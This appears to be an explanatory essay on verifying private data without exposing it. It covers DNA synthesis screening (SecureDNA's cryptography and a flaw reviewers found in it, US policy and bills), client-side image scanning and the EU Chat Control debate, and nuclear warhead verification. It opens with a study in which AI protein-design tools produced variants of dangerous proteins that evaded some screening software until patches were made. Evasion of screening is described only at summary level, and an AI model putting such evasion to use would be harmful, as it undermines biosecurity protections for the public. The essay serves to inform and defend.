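Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software no longer recognized them. Working only on computers, they generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. Some screening tools missed many of the variants. Before publishing, the researchers told the tools' developers about the problem and helped them prepare updates. After the updates, the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants judged most likely to work.

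The journal *Science* published the findings but not all the data and methods. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the rest in tiers, with stricter conditions for more hazardous material. Researchers who want access must explain who they are and what they plan to do, and IBBIS has experts review the requests. This allows qualified people to check the work without revealing the gaps to everyone. It also makes IBBIS the kind of trusted third party that Trask and colleagues warned about, since someone has to make sure it doesn't admit the wrong people or turn away legitimate critics.

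Some biosecurity specialists would also conceal which DNA companies screen their orders. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls this "strategic ambiguity". It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and auto theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it. Similarly, an attacker who can't tell which companies screen risks an investigation with every order. The think tank therefore opposes public lists of companies that screen, since they would show attackers which ones to avoid.

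The comparison has limits. In IFP's modeling, screening gives almost no protection when only a few companies do it, and the benefit rises quickly only once 50% to 60% do. IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030. Deterrence also depends on what happens after an order is flagged. A transmitter in a stolen car leads the police to it, but if a company only declines an order, the customer can try another company.

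The United States released a national screening policy in November 2026. The next day, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) wrote on behalf of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio that they still wanted to develop ways of passing signs of misuse to law enforcement. They conceded that technical advances might eventually make DNA screening less robust than they had hoped.

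Ambiguity also makes it harder for honest customers to choose responsible suppliers. IFP describes a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers needed a supplier that screened to qualify for US research grants, and those customers had to know that it did. A regulator could resolve part of this conflict by keeping a confidential register for funders, sending test orders to companies, and publishing the share of orders caught without naming the companies that failed.

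## Comparing private data with a list without reading it

The easiest way to check private data against a list is to collect all the data and search it. The FBI did this in a real case much like Garfinkel's example of the three robbed banks. It searched cell-tower records for a phone that had been near several robberies by the High Country Bandits, arrested the phone's owner and proved he was one of the robbers. It had also collected the numbers of about 149,999 other people, whose only connection to the crimes was a phone near a tower.

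In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014), the Yale computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum proposed "intersection warrants", which would give investigators only the overlap between the lists. Their design combines cryptography with checks and balances, according to Quartz's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals*. Several agencies, such as the police, a court and an oversight body, each hold a secret key. Each agency in turn uses its key to scramble every number on every list. The order in which they do this doesn't affect the result, so a phone number that appears on three lists ends up as the same code on all three.

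Multiplication gives a rough idea of how this works. Suppose two agencies have the keys 3 and 5, and each scrambles a number by multiplying it by its key. Phone number 7 becomes 105 on every list, whichever agency goes first. Neither agency can get from 105 back to 7 without the other. The real protocol uses operations that are much harder to reverse. The agencies compare the codes and unscramble only those that appear on every list. A warrant can also limit how many they may unscramble, so that a badly planned search doesn't expose many people.

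The first version took just under two hours in a test with 150,000 users, and a later one took about ten and a half minutes, so speed is no longer much of a reason to collect everything. But the overlap could include an innocent person, such as a courier who serves all the towns involved. The designers therefore added rules that cryptography can't replace, such as eventually notifying people whose records the agencies opened and publishing statistics on the searches.

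Similar methods can compare figures as well as names. The tax-fraud system that Estonia tested but did not adopt matched the sales companies declared against the purchases their customers declared.

### How SecureDNA checks an order

DNA screening is harder because orders may contain trade secrets, the list of hazards may be dangerous to reveal, and a company needs an answer for every order while the customer waits. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how SecureDNA tries to meet all three demands.

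Software on the DNA company's own computer first cuts the order into short, overlapping windows. The shortest are 30 letters long, so an order of 1,000 letters contains 971 of them. SecureDNA cuts up known hazards in the same way, adds variants that it predicts would function similarly, and removes windows that also occur in harmless genes. Comparing hashes can then show whether any window in the order exactly matches one on the list.

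However, plain hashes would not keep the windows secret, for the same reason they don't protect phone numbers. Someone with a lot of computing power could try all of the roughly billion billion possible 30-letter windows, and someone who started with published genomes would need far fewer guesses. The database's operator could read orders this way, and the company could read the list.

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so nobody without the key can test guesses. But if the company and the database shared a key, each could still test guesses about the other's data.

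SecureDNA therefore gives the key to a separate key server, which helps to calculate each hash without receiving the window itself. The company first disguises, or "blinds", the window with a secret random number. Suppose the window's code is 2 and the random number is 3. The company sends the key server 2³, or 8. The server's secret key is 4, so it calculates 8⁴ and returns 4,096. The company removes the disguise by taking the cube root, which gives 16. This is 2⁴, the keyed hash of the window. The company gets the hash without learning the key, and the key server receives only the 8. Anyone could work out a key as small as 4, but the real system uses a kind of arithmetic that makes finding the key impractical.

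The key server also limits how many windows it will process. The limit is high enough for the fastest plausible DNA production but too low for anyone to work out the list by guessing.

A single key server would be a weak point. A hacker who broke into it could uncover both orders and hazards, and DNA production would stop whenever it went offline. In the final design, five servers each hold a share of the key, and any three can do the work. The method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. For the key 4, the curve might be 4 + *x* + *x*². Its heights at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 6, 10, 16, 24 and 34, and each server gets one of these numbers. Any three are enough to work out the whole curve, including its height at *x* = 0, which is the key. With the first three shares, the calculation is:

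3 × 6 − 3 × 10 + 16 = 4

In the real system's arithmetic, two shares reveal nothing about the key. The servers never assemble the key. Each applies its own share to the blinded window, and the company combines the three results. The servers also refresh their shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, so a thief would have to steal three shares within the same period.

Finally, the company sends the finished hashes to a database server that holds the hashed list. The server replies "accepted", "alert" or "denied". A denial is advisory for a company but binding for a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA inside a laboratory. The reply comes with a signed and dated statement of how many windows the server checked and against which version of the list. The company can keep this as proof that it screened the order.

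| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | The order, which it needs in order to make the DNA, and the result | The key and the rest of the list |
| Key servers | Roughly how many windows the company is checking | The windows, their hashes and the list |
| Database server | The order's length, any windows it shares with other orders, and which hashed entries it matches | The letters of the order and of the list |

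So the database gets slightly more information than a yes or no. It also counts the matches each customer or machine certificate produces, which helps SecureDNA notice someone probing the list.

### What the trial found

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. These contained 67 million base pairs, or letters, of which 6 million stored digital data and had no biological purpose. The system flagged 0.91% of the genes and denied 0.41%. The researchers found no random false alarms. The system flagged none of the data-storage DNA, and every gene it denied was closely related to the hazard it matched.

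Screening an order took less time than loading a typical DNA company's website. The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run and could check 10 billion base pairs annually. Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 of additional hardware would be enough to screen all the DNA made in the world for the next five years.

These results are impressive, but a system with no random false alarms can still flag innocent people because, like the detection dogs, it detects a signature rather than the act itself. The orders came from real customers, and the trial produced no evidence that any of them intended harm. If none did, every denial affected an innocent buyer, even though the software had identified the sequence correctly.

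SecureDNA tries to close this gap with exemptions. A laboratory's biosafety officer can sign a digital token that allows its researchers to order the hazards they have permission to study. A vaccine laboratory could then order bird flu genes without delay. When someone uses a token to order a publicly known hazard, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department. This seems a reasonable way to handle most matches, because the people notified already know about the research.

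### A flaw outside the mathematics

SecureDNA's designers include Shamir and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA encryption, and cryptographers have published proofs for its central calculation. Even so, outside experts found a serious weakness in the system built around that calculation. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues presented their findings in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) and at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026.

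Sherman and colleagues found a flaw in the procedure that SecureDNA's system used to authenticate computers to one another, not in the underlying cryptography. Authentication was meant to work in both directions, but the key servers and the database could not reliably verify who was contacting them. Under some conditions, an attacker could pose as an honest company and get around the limits on queries that help keep the list secret. Sherman and colleagues proposed a fix and told SecureDNA's team, which adopted it in version 1.1.0.

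The team replied that it also relied on monitoring to detect and stop unusual behavior. The published description did not mention this monitoring, and the outside experts had not seen its code. The team also considered the list's secrecy less important than the privacy of orders, since most known hazards are already public. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, noting that a much simpler design would be enough if the list did not need protection.

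Mistakes of this kind are easy to miss. Sherman and colleagues cite a well-known procedure for proving identity, published in 1978, whose flaw went unnoticed for 17 years until a researcher analyzed the procedure with software. A proof covers only the part of a system that its authors describe mathematically. SecureDNA had no full written specification of its procedures, so the reviewers had to reconstruct them, partly from the source code. A designer should publish both the specification and the code, and pay for an independent review before anyone relies on the system.

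Customers' privacy also depends on who runs the servers. Sherman and colleagues describe SecureDNA as a network of independent authorities, but in the 2024 prototype, SecureDNA itself operated both the key servers and the database. Splitting a key among five machines defends well against hackers, but it protects customers from the operator only if the operator controls fewer than three of the machines.

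### From a private answer to a report with a name

US policy now calls for screening to do more than return a private answer. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued NSTM-6, the national screening policy that Sentinel Bio welcomed. Two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, describe its main provisions in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

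- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA), using a screener that NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested and approved.
- Suppliers must confirm their customers' identities and keep records for at least eight years.
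- Screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report concerns that they can't resolve.

The earlier 2024 framework set the minimum sequence length for screening at 200 nucleotides and planned to lower it to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. That framework relied heavily on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Under NSTM-6, NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both screeners and suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against their whole institution.

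The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was concerned that NIST may not have enough money to prepare, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting. Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, also welcomed the policy but expected it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

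NSTM-6 moves a long way toward identified reporting. In SecureDNA's basic design, the answer goes only to the company that asked, which already knows the order. Under NSTM-6, a match can bring a customer to the attention of the FBI. There is a good reason for this: a match alone doesn't reveal the buyer's intent. Senator Amy Klobuchar, in a press release from Senator Cotton's office, said that sellers should know "who their customers are and how they will use genetic material".

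The number of reports could be substantial. Baum and colleagues estimated that SecureDNA would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. The United States accounts for 30% to 40% of purchases (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). If it accounts for the same share of denials, it would have up to about 15,000 a year. The number of reports will depend on NIST's list, the share of buyers with federal funding and the treatment of approved laboratories. Most reports would probably concern legitimate scientists, and over time the FBI could build a fairly complete record of who works with dangerous pathogens.

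The identity checks and the records go further, because they also affect customers whose orders match nothing. In the trial, 96% of sequences had no match. Investigators would value old records after an attack, and an open letter in June 2026, reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), called for mandatory recordkeeping as well as screening. But keeping readable orders for eight years would recreate the kind of collection that private comparison was meant to make unnecessary.

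Baum and colleagues suggest that companies could store only the hashes of past orders, while trusted parties hold shares of the old keys and release them after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search past orders for a newly discovered hazard without reading the rest. A screener could also limit its first report to the FBI to the hazard that matched and the supplier that received the order. The supplier would reveal the customer's name if its own checks left a concern unresolved. NIST still has to standardize the reporting procedures, so it could consider such designs.

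### The bills in Congress

NSTM-6 does not cover privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. A later administration could also revise it without Congress's approval. Two bipartisan bills would put screening into law, but neither had passed when NTI reviewed them in mid-November 2026.

U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) in January 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would cover every company that sells people in the United States synthetic DNA or the machines that make it, whoever funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules, which would include identity checks, audits and surprise tests. A company that broke them could owe up to $750,000 in damages.

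The bill would also have companies send information about potentially dangerous orders to a shared system, run by the department or an independent organization, that could detect patterns across suppliers. It requires "privacy-preserving submission" but does not define the term. The term could mean a comparison like SecureDNA's, in which the shared system never reads an order, or only a promise to keep a readable database confidential. The bill would exempt the customer information in these submissions from public-records requests, which would protect customers from outsiders but not from the government. Congress could clarify the requirement by stating what information the shared system may obtain before and after it finds a match.

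The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31 and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

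## Scanning phones and messages for illegal images

A messaging company can deliver messages without reading them, unlike a DNA company, which has to read an order to fill it. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can unscramble a message, so the company can't read it. A monitor can still look for illegal images by checking messages on the phone, before encryption or after decryption. Engineers call this client-side scanning, and it has caused the longest public argument about whether a narrow monitor can stay narrow.

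### Codes that survive small changes

An offender can defeat an ordinary hash by trimming one row of pixels from a picture, but a perceptual hash is designed to give similar pictures similar codes.

In a simplified version, the software shrinks a picture to four squares, measures the brightness of each, and writes 1 for a square brighter than the average and 0 for a darker one. If the squares measure 200, 50, 180 and 70, the average is 125 and the code is 1010. Brightening the whole picture by 10 raises the average to 135 but doesn't change the code.

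However, unrelated pictures can share a code. Any picture that is light on the left and dark on the right gives 1010, whether it shows a snowfield beside a forest or a white door beside a dark wall. Real systems, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, use much longer codes, and the operator decides how close two codes must be to count as a match. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

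### Apple's design

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan, which it never carried out, to check photos that American users were uploading to iCloud, its online storage service.

1. The phone calculates a perceptual hash, called NeuralHash, of each photo.
2. It compares the hash with a copy of the target list. Apple has blinded the list with a secret key, so the phone can't read the entries or tell whether the photo matches.
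3. It uploads the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher", which contains a low-resolution copy. Apple can remove the voucher's outer layer of encryption only if the photo matches.
4. The inner layer needs a key that the phone has split into shares, much as SecureDNA splits its key. Each matching photo supplies one share, and Apple needs about 30 to open any of the copies.
5. Once an account passes that threshold, Apple's servers check the copies with a second perceptual hash, and then an employee looks at them. If the employee confirms the match, Apple closes the account and reports it to NCMEC.

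The list would have included only images that child-protection organizations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied.

Apple said that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be less than one in a trillion per year. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021) reported three false matches in a test of 100 million innocent photos. To be cautious, Apple assumed a higher rate of one in a million when it set the threshold for flagging an account at 30 matches. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos would have about a one-in-ten chance of a single false match and almost no chance of 30.

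That calculation treats each false match as independent, like the repeated tests in the earlier table. But people take many near-identical photos of the same scene, and if one resembles a listed image, the others may too. Apple included the second hash and the employee's review partly for such cases. A drawback of the threshold is that Apple would never have learned about someone with 20 listed images.

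Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from software already on iPhones. Researchers soon made pairs of unrelated images with the same hash, and the company Roboflow found two such pairs occurring naturally in a standard image collection. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that the second hash would catch forgeries. This reasonably answered the fear that someone could be framed, because an attacker would have needed to plant about 30 images, get them past a hash that Apple kept secret, and fool a human reviewer.

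Evasion is a more serious problem. Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested several perceptual hashes and could alter more than 99.9% of images to avoid a match while preserving their content. They estimated that matching loosely enough to detect the altered copies would flag more than a billion images a day. The system would therefore mostly catch people who made no effort to hide, although there may be many of them.

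Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also began offering end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. It explained its reasons more fully in a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, which *Wired* published. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new ways to attack it, and that looking for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands to search other content and other encrypted services.

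Apple kept a separate feature that detects nudity in pictures sent to or from children's devices. It blurs the picture and warns the child, but sends no report to Apple or the police. The lack of reporting makes the feature much harder to turn into surveillance, but it also means the feature does nothing to stop an adult who wants such pictures.

### The argument of *Bugs in Our Pockets*

Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (2021) set out the main case against client-side scanning in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. The 14 computer scientists included Ronald Rivest, who also helped to design SecureDNA, so the objection is not to private matching as such. Their argument runs roughly like this:

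1. A phone holds its owner's messages, photos, notes and movements, including a great deal that the owner has never shared with anyone.
2. Once scanning software is on the phone, only a policy confines it to certain files, such as photos on their way to the cloud. A software update could extend it to the rest.
3. The software finds whatever its list or model describes.
4. The list has to stay hidden, so users can't see when someone adds a different kind of target.
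5. Governments will demand additions, and a company that has built the system can no longer answer that it has no way to comply.

The scope of client-side scanning depends on a list and a policy that people can change without users knowing. Abelson and colleagues called it "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". They added that the scanner would be a target for hackers, and offenders could study the copy on their own phones to learn how to avoid it.

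The points about what phones contain and what the software can match are hard to dispute. Apple partly addressed the concern about secrecy. Every iPhone would carry the same list, and Apple would publish a hash of it, so nobody could secretly put a different list on one dissident's phone. But the hash would change with every routine update, and users could not tell from it what Apple had added. The proofs that Scheffler and colleagues later designed would only partly solve this problem.

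The prediction about governments matters most. Apple promised to refuse any request to scan for other content. It had resisted the FBI over a locked iPhone in 2016, but in 2017 it removed apps for getting around censorship from its Chinese store because Chinese law required it. A promise to refuse is weaker than being unable to comply, and better cryptography does not change that. Two of Scheffler's co-authors, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, had built a similar system before Apple announced its own. They wrote in The Washington Post that they had concluded the technology was dangerous because a government could use it for censorship.

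### The reply from child protection

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior technical officials at Britain's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agencies, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that online child abuse should not be treated as a single problem. They described seven kinds of harm, from teenagers sharing pictures of themselves to live-streamed abuse, and said that each needs its own safeguards and its own balance between safety and privacy. To detect known images, they proposed, much as Apple had, using a list that several child-protection groups around the world agree on. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, but conceded that more work was needed.

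They also argued that doing nothing harms children. British authorities received more than 100,000 reports from NCMEC in 2021, and most such reports begin with companies' scans. *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*, a European Commission statement reposted by CDE Almería, gives more recent figures: companies' reports contained 61.8 million files, reports of grooming (an adult's approaches to a child for sexual purposes) had risen more than 30-fold in five years, and up to 80% of investigations into child sexual abuse began with reports from online services. According to the leaked record *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025), the Commission told governments that police often learn of the abuse only through these images, because many victims are too young to understand it and the abuser is often someone close to them.

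These numbers show that scanning produces a large share of police leads. They are a poorer measure of how much abuse there is, because one image can circulate for years and generate many reports, and reports also rise when companies look harder. Not all reports are correct, either. Germany's federal police received about 206,000 from NCMEC in 2024 and judged only around half to involve a crime under German law. This is far better than the thousand-to-one error in the earlier example, but roughly 100,000 reports still passed on material that was not criminal in Germany.

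Ross Anderson, who co-wrote *Bugs in Our Pockets*, replied to Levy and Robinson in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022). He argued that preventing abuse depends mainly on local police, social workers and teachers, and that scanning could swamp them with false alarms. The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about whether institutions can keep the list limited to its purpose and whether police would use the extra reports well.

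### From known images to conversations

EU lawmakers have been debating these arguments since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation to combat child sexual abuse, which opponents call "Chat Control". The proposal would have let a court or independent authority order a service to search its users' messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, for three kinds of target.

| Target | Method | What the software has to judge |
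|---|---|---|
| Known images | Perceptual hashes and a list | Whether two pictures are the same |
| New images | A program trained on earlier images | Whether a picture shows a child, and whether it is sexual |
| Grooming | Analysis of text and of who contacts whom | What an adult wants from a child |

Each act in the table is harder to detect on its own than the one above it. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a case involving new images. A father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged them, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. No one could tell from the picture alone that it was meant for a doctor. Grooming is even harder to detect because the offense lies in an adult's intentions,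 which software has to guess from private conversations.

The proposal stalled over these powers. Critics, including several governments, warned of blanket surveillance (Pingen 2025, *CSAM Regulation*). In 2023 the European Parliament accepted compulsory searches only by court order and only against users already known for such offenses (Agence Europe, *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse*). The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, dropped compulsory scanning in November 2025. Their reasons included users' rights, cybersecurity and doubts about whether accurate technology existed (Agence Europe, *Online child abuse content Danish Presidency of EU Council gets green light*). They wanted to make voluntary scanning permanent instead. The child-rights group Eurochild welcomed the permanence but was concerned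 that companies would have no duty to scan.

### A temporary permission, renewed

Voluntary scanning already had a temporary legal basis, an exception to the EU's rules on confidential communications. Companies needed the exception to keep scanning after those rules began to cover webmail and messaging in December 2020. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo now use it.

| Law | End date | Main change |
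|---|---|---|
| 2021 regulation | August 3, 2024 | Allowed scanning for known images, new images and grooming |
| 2024 extension | April 3, 2026 | More time |
| 2026 regulation | April 3, 2028 | Revived the permission after a lapse and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages |

The second renewal nearly failed. Parliament wanted to allow searches for new images and grooming only after someone had made a concrete report, and to end the permission in August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. Talks with the Council broke down, and Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228 on March 26, 2026. Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that investigations would slow sharply, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. The permission lapsed on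 April 3.

The EU could not extend a law that had already expired, so it adopted the old text as a new law, with amendments. In July, Members of Parliament added an exclusion for encrypted messages, which the Council accepted. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". For client-side scanning, the most important words are "will be", because they also cover messages that the phone has not yet encrypted.

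For other messages, the law still permits all three kinds of search, without a judge's approval or any suspicion of the user. It does impose several limits:

- A person must confirm a new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it.
- Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out what the messages are about.
- Companies must delete data on suspected abuse within 12 months and publish the error rates of their technologies every year.

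The published error rates could settle much of the dispute about accuracy. But the Commission has 18 months to evaluate the law, so its report may not arrive until early 2028, a few months before the permission expires. By then the permission, which was meant to last three years, will have been in force for almost seven, apart from the gap in 2026.

### Who may be scanned, and who decides

The permanent regulation is still under negotiation. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, summed up the dispute as a choice between letting companies scan all users and making them scan suspects. Parliament favours the second option, which would be mandatory but affect far fewer people. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, its negotiators insist that searches target individual users, have a judge's permission and look only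 for known material. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that the courts would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance.

Parliament's version is narrower than the 2022 proposal because the judge must have a reason to suspect a particular person. The 2022 proposal also involved courts, but an order would have applied to a whole service or part of one. The drawback of Parliament's version is that it would miss abusers whom nobody suspects, and the Commission's strongest argument concerns children whose abuse nobody has noticed.

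Governments also disagree. According to anoni.net's *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a German diplomatic cable of November 18 listed at least nine that want voluntary scanning for known images, new images and grooming, while others would stop at new images or at known ones. France and Hungary treated the inclusion of grooming as a red line. In the 2025 record, the Commission defended the technology as the same kind that companies use against spam and malware. The software is comparable, but a mistake in this kind of scanning can lead to someone being reported to the police, unlike a spam filter's mistake.

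The exclusion of end-to-end encrypted messages from scanning no longer seems settled. In the spring, the presidency of the Council of the EU (2026) noted that both sides' positions excluded these messages, and it expected the two sides to agree. But when the Council accepted the July amendments, it said they did not bind it on the permanent law, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. On December 1 a French news outlet published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency. The German Bar Association, which opposes scanning without suspicion, said the proposal would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, which could allow client-side scanning.

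Nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a post by a former member of Parliament who campaigns against the regulation. The governments' ambassadors met on December 2 to discuss a negotiating mandate. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), published that afternoon, did not report the outcome and described important points as unresolved. The next negotiation, planned as the last, is due on December 8. If it fails, companies can continue scanning unencrypted messages under the temporary law until April 2028.

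## Verifying a nuclear warhead without learning its design

A warhead inspection can go ahead only if the host, the country that owns the warhead, agrees to every part of it. The inspectors need to be sure that an object headed for dismantlement is a real warhead, because the host could otherwise hand over a dummy and keep the weapon. But the host must not reveal the weapon's materials, their amounts or their shape. Those details could help another country build or improve its own weapons, and *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) notes a widespread view that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids disclosing them.

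Treaties between the United States and Russia mostly avoided the problem by limiting missiles, bombers and launchers, which are easier to count. New START, the last of these treaties, also capped each country's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550. Its inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. They used radiation detectors only to confirm the host's declarations that certain objects were non-nuclear. This is much easier than verifying a warhead, because measuring an object with no nuclear material in it reveals no nuclear secrets.

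The treaty left out warheads in storage and shorter-range weapons. The US government estimates that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range weapons, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025). Limits on them would probably require inspectors to examine warheads directly. No country has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another's warheads under an arms control agreement (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*).

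### Attributes and templates

Inspectors could recognize a warhead by measuring the radiation it emits or how it blocks a beam. They could use the measurement in two ways.

In the attribute method, the two sides agree on a few non-secret properties, such as containing more than a set mass of plutonium, and a device checks the warhead for them. The thresholds have to be loose, because a precise one would give away the design. If a warhead holds 4 kilograms of plutonium and the rule requires at least 2, the host could remove almost half the plutonium and still pass. Worse, the host knows in advance exactly which kinds of cheating the device will miss, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston observed in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper.

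In the template method, the device compares each object with a reference warhead that the inspectors already trust. This can reveal missing material and tell one type of warhead from another. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that the method can also take minutes rather than hours and use simpler detectors. But someone has to store the reference measurement, which is itself secret, and the inspectors need a reason to believe the reference warhead is real.

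### Information barriers

With either method, the raw measurement would reveal too much about the warhead's design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurement, keeps it secret, and shows the inspector only whether the item passed, for example with a green or red light.

Both sides have to trust the measuring device. The host must be sure that it leaks nothing, whether through a hidden transmitter or a malfunction. The inspectors must be sure that the light reflects a real measurement and that the host has no hidden switch to turn it green. Inspectors could settle their doubts by taking the device apart afterward, but the host has good reason to refuse because the device has by then measured a secret object.

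Random selection gives the host a little protection against rigged inspection devices. In a procedure that Kowitt and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply several identical devices, and the host takes apart all but two randomly chosen ones to look for tampering. If the inspectors supplied ten devices and needed two rigged ones to survive, they would succeed only one time in 45. But a single rigged device would survive one time in five, so the host would want far more than ten devices if one were enough to leak the secret.

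The most ambitious official effort was the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Russia and the United States planned to place plutonium from their weapons programs under permanent monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), even while it was in classified forms (Shea, *The Trilateral Initiative*). The agency's normal inspections were designed for civilian material and would have exposed secrets. US researchers built a prototype that checked six attributes.

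They demonstrated it to a Russian delegation in 2000. The operators first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the results in full view, then switched to secure mode and measured a real weapon component. Next they remeasured one of the unclassified samples, chosen by the Russians, to show that the device still gave consistent answers. Finally, they showed that the device shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier. The repeat measurement could expose a faulty device, but it could not rule out a hidden switch that someone used only while the secret component was inside.

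The three partners also drafted a model legal agreement. The initiative ended because political priorities changed in Washington and Moscow, though scientists demonstrated another prototype in 2009.

Britain and Norway started a joint project in 2007, the first of its kind between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. Their first information barrier detected cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for weapons material. The second measured the ratio of two isotopes of plutonium, forms of the element whose atoms differ in mass. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) also reported on an exercise in Norway in June 2009, in which the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons the inspectors. The exercise tested managed access, in which the host may cover, switch off or restrict anything unrelated to the inspection's purpose. According to the UK-Norway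 Initiative (2015), the partners held a second exercise in Britain in 2010 and later added a third line of research, on what gives people confidence in verification.

An American–British dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed that this confidence could be easily disrupted, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. Kütt and Glaser concluded that, after three decades of research, no information barrier had satisfied both a host and an inspector.

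### Simpler machines

Kütt and Glaser thought the electronics were too complex to check for hidden switches. The Trilateral prototype used five computers, and any of the billions of transistors in a modern processor might be part of such a switch. They therefore built an information barrier using an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped them all. Its designers are very unlikely to have planted a flaw for cheating at warhead inspections decades later. The machine could detect subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes.

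Kowitt and colleagues went further and removed computers from the measurement. Their device has about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each around a centimeter in size, which either side can X-ray or test. Only 15 of them carry the sensitive raw signal.

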